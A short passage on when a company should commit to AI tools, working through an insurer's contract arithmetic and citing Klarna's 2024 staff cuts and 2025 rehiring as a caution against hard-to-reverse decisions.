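With one-year contracts, the insurer loses $200,000 in the first case and saves $300,000 in the second, so they are worth choosing if the chance of a better product is above 40%. A new model generation within a year is more likely than that, but it may not lead to a product that suits this insurer and costs $400,000 less. A company that has recorded how much earlier releases improved its own results can estimate that chance better than one that relies on announcements.

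The case for acting on a forecast is weaker when the decision is hard to undo. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it let its workforce shrink. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. If the insurer waits one quarter too long to reduce its claims team, it pays three months of unnecessary wages. If it dismisses the team for a model that disappoints, it pays for redundancies, recruitment and training, and its customers wait longer. It makes sense to delay a decision like that until a model has passed the test, even if the manager is confident that a better one is coming.
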